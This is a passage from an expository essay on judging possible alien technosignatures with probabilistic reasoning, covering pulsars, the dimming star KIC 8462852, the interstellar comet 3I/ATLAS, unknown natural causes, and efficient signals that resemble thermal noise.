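Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a beacon were 1 to a million before the first signal, and that the pulses were 10,000 times more likely to come from a beacon than from nature. The first signal would raise the odds to 1 to 100. If the source were a new kind of natural object, there would probably be others, so the probability of finding a second might be one half. If it were a beacon, a second would mean that two separate civilisations were signalling to us in a similar way. That would be a great coincidence, with a probability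 of perhaps 1 in 10,000. Finding a second source would therefore lower the odds of beacons to 1 to 500,000.

This calculation doesn't require knowing what the natural object is, so the second source made a natural explanation much more probable before astronomers agreed on one. They soon settled on neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of exploded stars, which sweep a beam of radio waves past the Earth as they spin. Physicists had suggested in the 1930s that neutron stars might exist, but few astronomers expected them to produce regular radio pulses.

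### The dimming of KIC 8462852

Volunteers searching data from NASA's Kepler telescope noticed that a star called KIC 8462852 sometimes faded irregularly, once by about 22%. A planet the size of Jupiter would block less than 1% of the star's light. Tabetha Boyajian and her colleagues described the star in 2015 and thought comet fragments were the best explanation. Jason Wright and his colleagues proposed that astronomers also look for signs of a swarm of artificial structures.

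The star had no detectable infrared excess. This counted against both a swarm that gave off heat in all directions and a large cloud of warm dust, so it did little to decide between them. Colour was a better test, because a solid panel blocks red and blue light equally, while very fine dust blocks more blue than red. When the star faded again in 2017, by 1 to 2.5%, Boyajian and a large group of observers measured it in several colours and found that blue light faded more. If fine dust would give this result half the time and solid panels one time in a thousand, the measurement favours dust by 500 to 1. It doesn't show where the dust came from, which astronomers still disagree about.

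### A comet from another star

On 1 July 2025 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object seen passing through the Solar System. Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and Avi Loeb soon asked whether it might be alien technology. It travelled within 5° of the plane of the Earth's orbit, in the opposite direction to the planets, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.2%. They also thought its close passes by Venus, Mars and Jupiter were improbable. But they wrote that it was most likely a comet, and presented their paper largely as an exercise.

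The 0.2% is correct for an orbit tilted at random, but the chance of finding something odd is higher. An orbit just as close to the plane but in the same direction as the planets would surely have seemed remarkable too, which doubles the figure. An unusual speed, size, colour or date of arrival might also have seemed remarkable. If there were 100 independent features, each with a 1% chance of looking remarkable, an ordinary comet would have at least one that did 63% of the time. The collectors of eoliths made a similar mistake when they picked the most tool-like flints from a gravel bed.

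Other claims concerned its chemistry. Its gas was unusually rich in carbon dioxide, and a telescope in Chile detected nickel vapour but at first no iron. Loeb compared this nickel without iron to the products of industrial refining. But astronomers had already found nickel vapour around ordinary comets and around 2I/Borisov, the previous interstellar visitor, and they detected iron in 3I/ATLAS as it came closer to the Sun. Differences from earlier interstellar visitors were also weak evidence, because there had been only two. If we initially assume that the share of interstellar objects with some feature is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, then even after two visitors with the feature, the chance that the third would lack it is one in four.

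Astronomers using many telescopes saw gas and dust coming off 3I/ATLAS, as expected of a comet. In December 2025 the Breakthrough Listen project searched it for radio signals with the Green Bank Telescope and found none, though the telescope could have detected a transmitter of about a tenth of a watt. The search would have missed a craft that wasn't transmitting, so the gas and dust are better evidence that the object is a comet. Astronomers classify it as one, though they are still studying its unusual composition. It passed Jupiter in March 2026 and is leaving the Solar System.

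### Natural causes that nobody has listed

In these cases, technology looked plausible partly because people compared it with too few natural causes, or underestimated how common those causes were. In 1967, people did not consider pulsing neutron stars. The Project Hephaistos comparison included background galaxies, but with too low an expected number. An observer can allow for "some natural cause not yet thought of", but it is hard to say how probable such a cause would make the evidence.

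Measuring the rate of false alarms avoids part of this difficulty. Blain suggests repeating the Hephaistos search at random positions in the sky instead of at the positions of stars. Any "Dyson spheres" found there would have to be background objects, and the count would include unidentified kinds of object. Ren and colleagues similarly measured 155 ordinary stars to see how far the infrared centre normally lies from the star. Neither method would reveal an unknown natural process in the stars being searched, since the random positions don't include those stars and the process may not occur in ordinary ones.

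Researchers can also report an upper limit. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) counted every star with a suitable infrared excess as a possible Dyson sphere, though it said that most of these were probably young or dying stars surrounded by dust. In the most favourable case, at most about 1 star in 100,000 could have a sphere of the kind considered. An undiscovered natural cause of the excess can only make the true number smaller.

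Another approach is to look for signals that natural sources seem physically unable to produce. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) proposes extremely short flashes and extremely narrow radio lines. A source can't brighten and fade much faster than light crosses it, and the random motion of atoms in a gas spreads its light over a range of frequencies. But these limits depend on knowing what natural sources exist. Light takes about 40 thousandths of a second to cross a white dwarf, the smallest kind of star that astronomers had observed by 1967. Bell's pulses were shorter than that, but they came from a neutron star, which is only about 20 kilometres wide. The neutron star in the Crab Nebula emits some radio bursts that last about two billionths of a second, because they come from small regions around it.

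In a 2023 paper on detecting alien life, the philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues argued that confidence in a detection should depend on how thoroughly scientists have explored the alternatives, and that for most proposed signs of life they haven't explored them very thoroughly. They recommended describing uncertainty in graded terms that reflect the amount and agreement of the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. This avoids false precision, but scientists still have to judge how much of the range of natural causes remains unknown.

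### Signals that look like noise

Astronomers could also make the opposite error and dismiss a product of technology as natural. Communication theory has a precise counterpart to Wolfram's suggestion that advanced technology might look like weather.

Suppose a sender uses four symbols. A makes up half of the message, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. Giving every symbol two binary digits wastes space, because A is so common. The sender could instead write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which takes 1.75 digits per symbol on average. If the symbols are independent, the resulting string of 0s and 1s has exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses. A pattern would let a reader predict some digits from others, and predictable digits carry less information than they could. Removing the patterns shortens the message and also removes what an eavesdropper might have noticed.

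Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this result to light and radio waves. They supposed that a sender has a fixed amount of energy and wants to convey as much information as possible. The sender should then choose among the possible arrangements of photons (particles of light) so that the receiver is as uncertain as possible beforehand. The formula for this uncertainty is the same as the one for entropy in physics, and a hot object in equilibrium also has the greatest entropy its energy allows. The average number of photons in a state of energy ε is therefore the same in both cases:

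n = 1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1)

where T is the temperature in units of energy. To someone without the code, the message would be indistinguishable from black-body radiation, the glow that an object gives off because of its temperature. A sender with more energy to spend would simply look hotter.

The result is a limit, and Lachmann and colleagues don't show how to build a transmitter that reaches it. The result also requires the sender to encode information in the directions of the photons, and the receiver to measure them. If the sender uses only timing, energy and polarisation, or broadcasts without knowing where the receivers are, the best spectrum has relatively more energy at low frequencies than a black-body spectrum, so an observer could easily tell the two apart.

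*Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) argues that real signals would be easier to recognise. A message centred on wavelengths of about a nanometre would look like an object at 3 million kelvin, hotter than the surface of any star. An efficient sender would also leave out the frequencies that gas and dust between the stars block most, which would produce sharp edges in the spectrum where a natural source would fade gradually.

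Efficient coding is a convergent means, because it would help any sender with a lot to say and limited energy. But a signal that is equally likely with or without a sender is no evidence of an optimiser, however skilfully it was made. Searches for narrow radio lines are therefore better suited to finding beacons, whose makers want strangers to notice them, than messages a civilisation sends for its own use.
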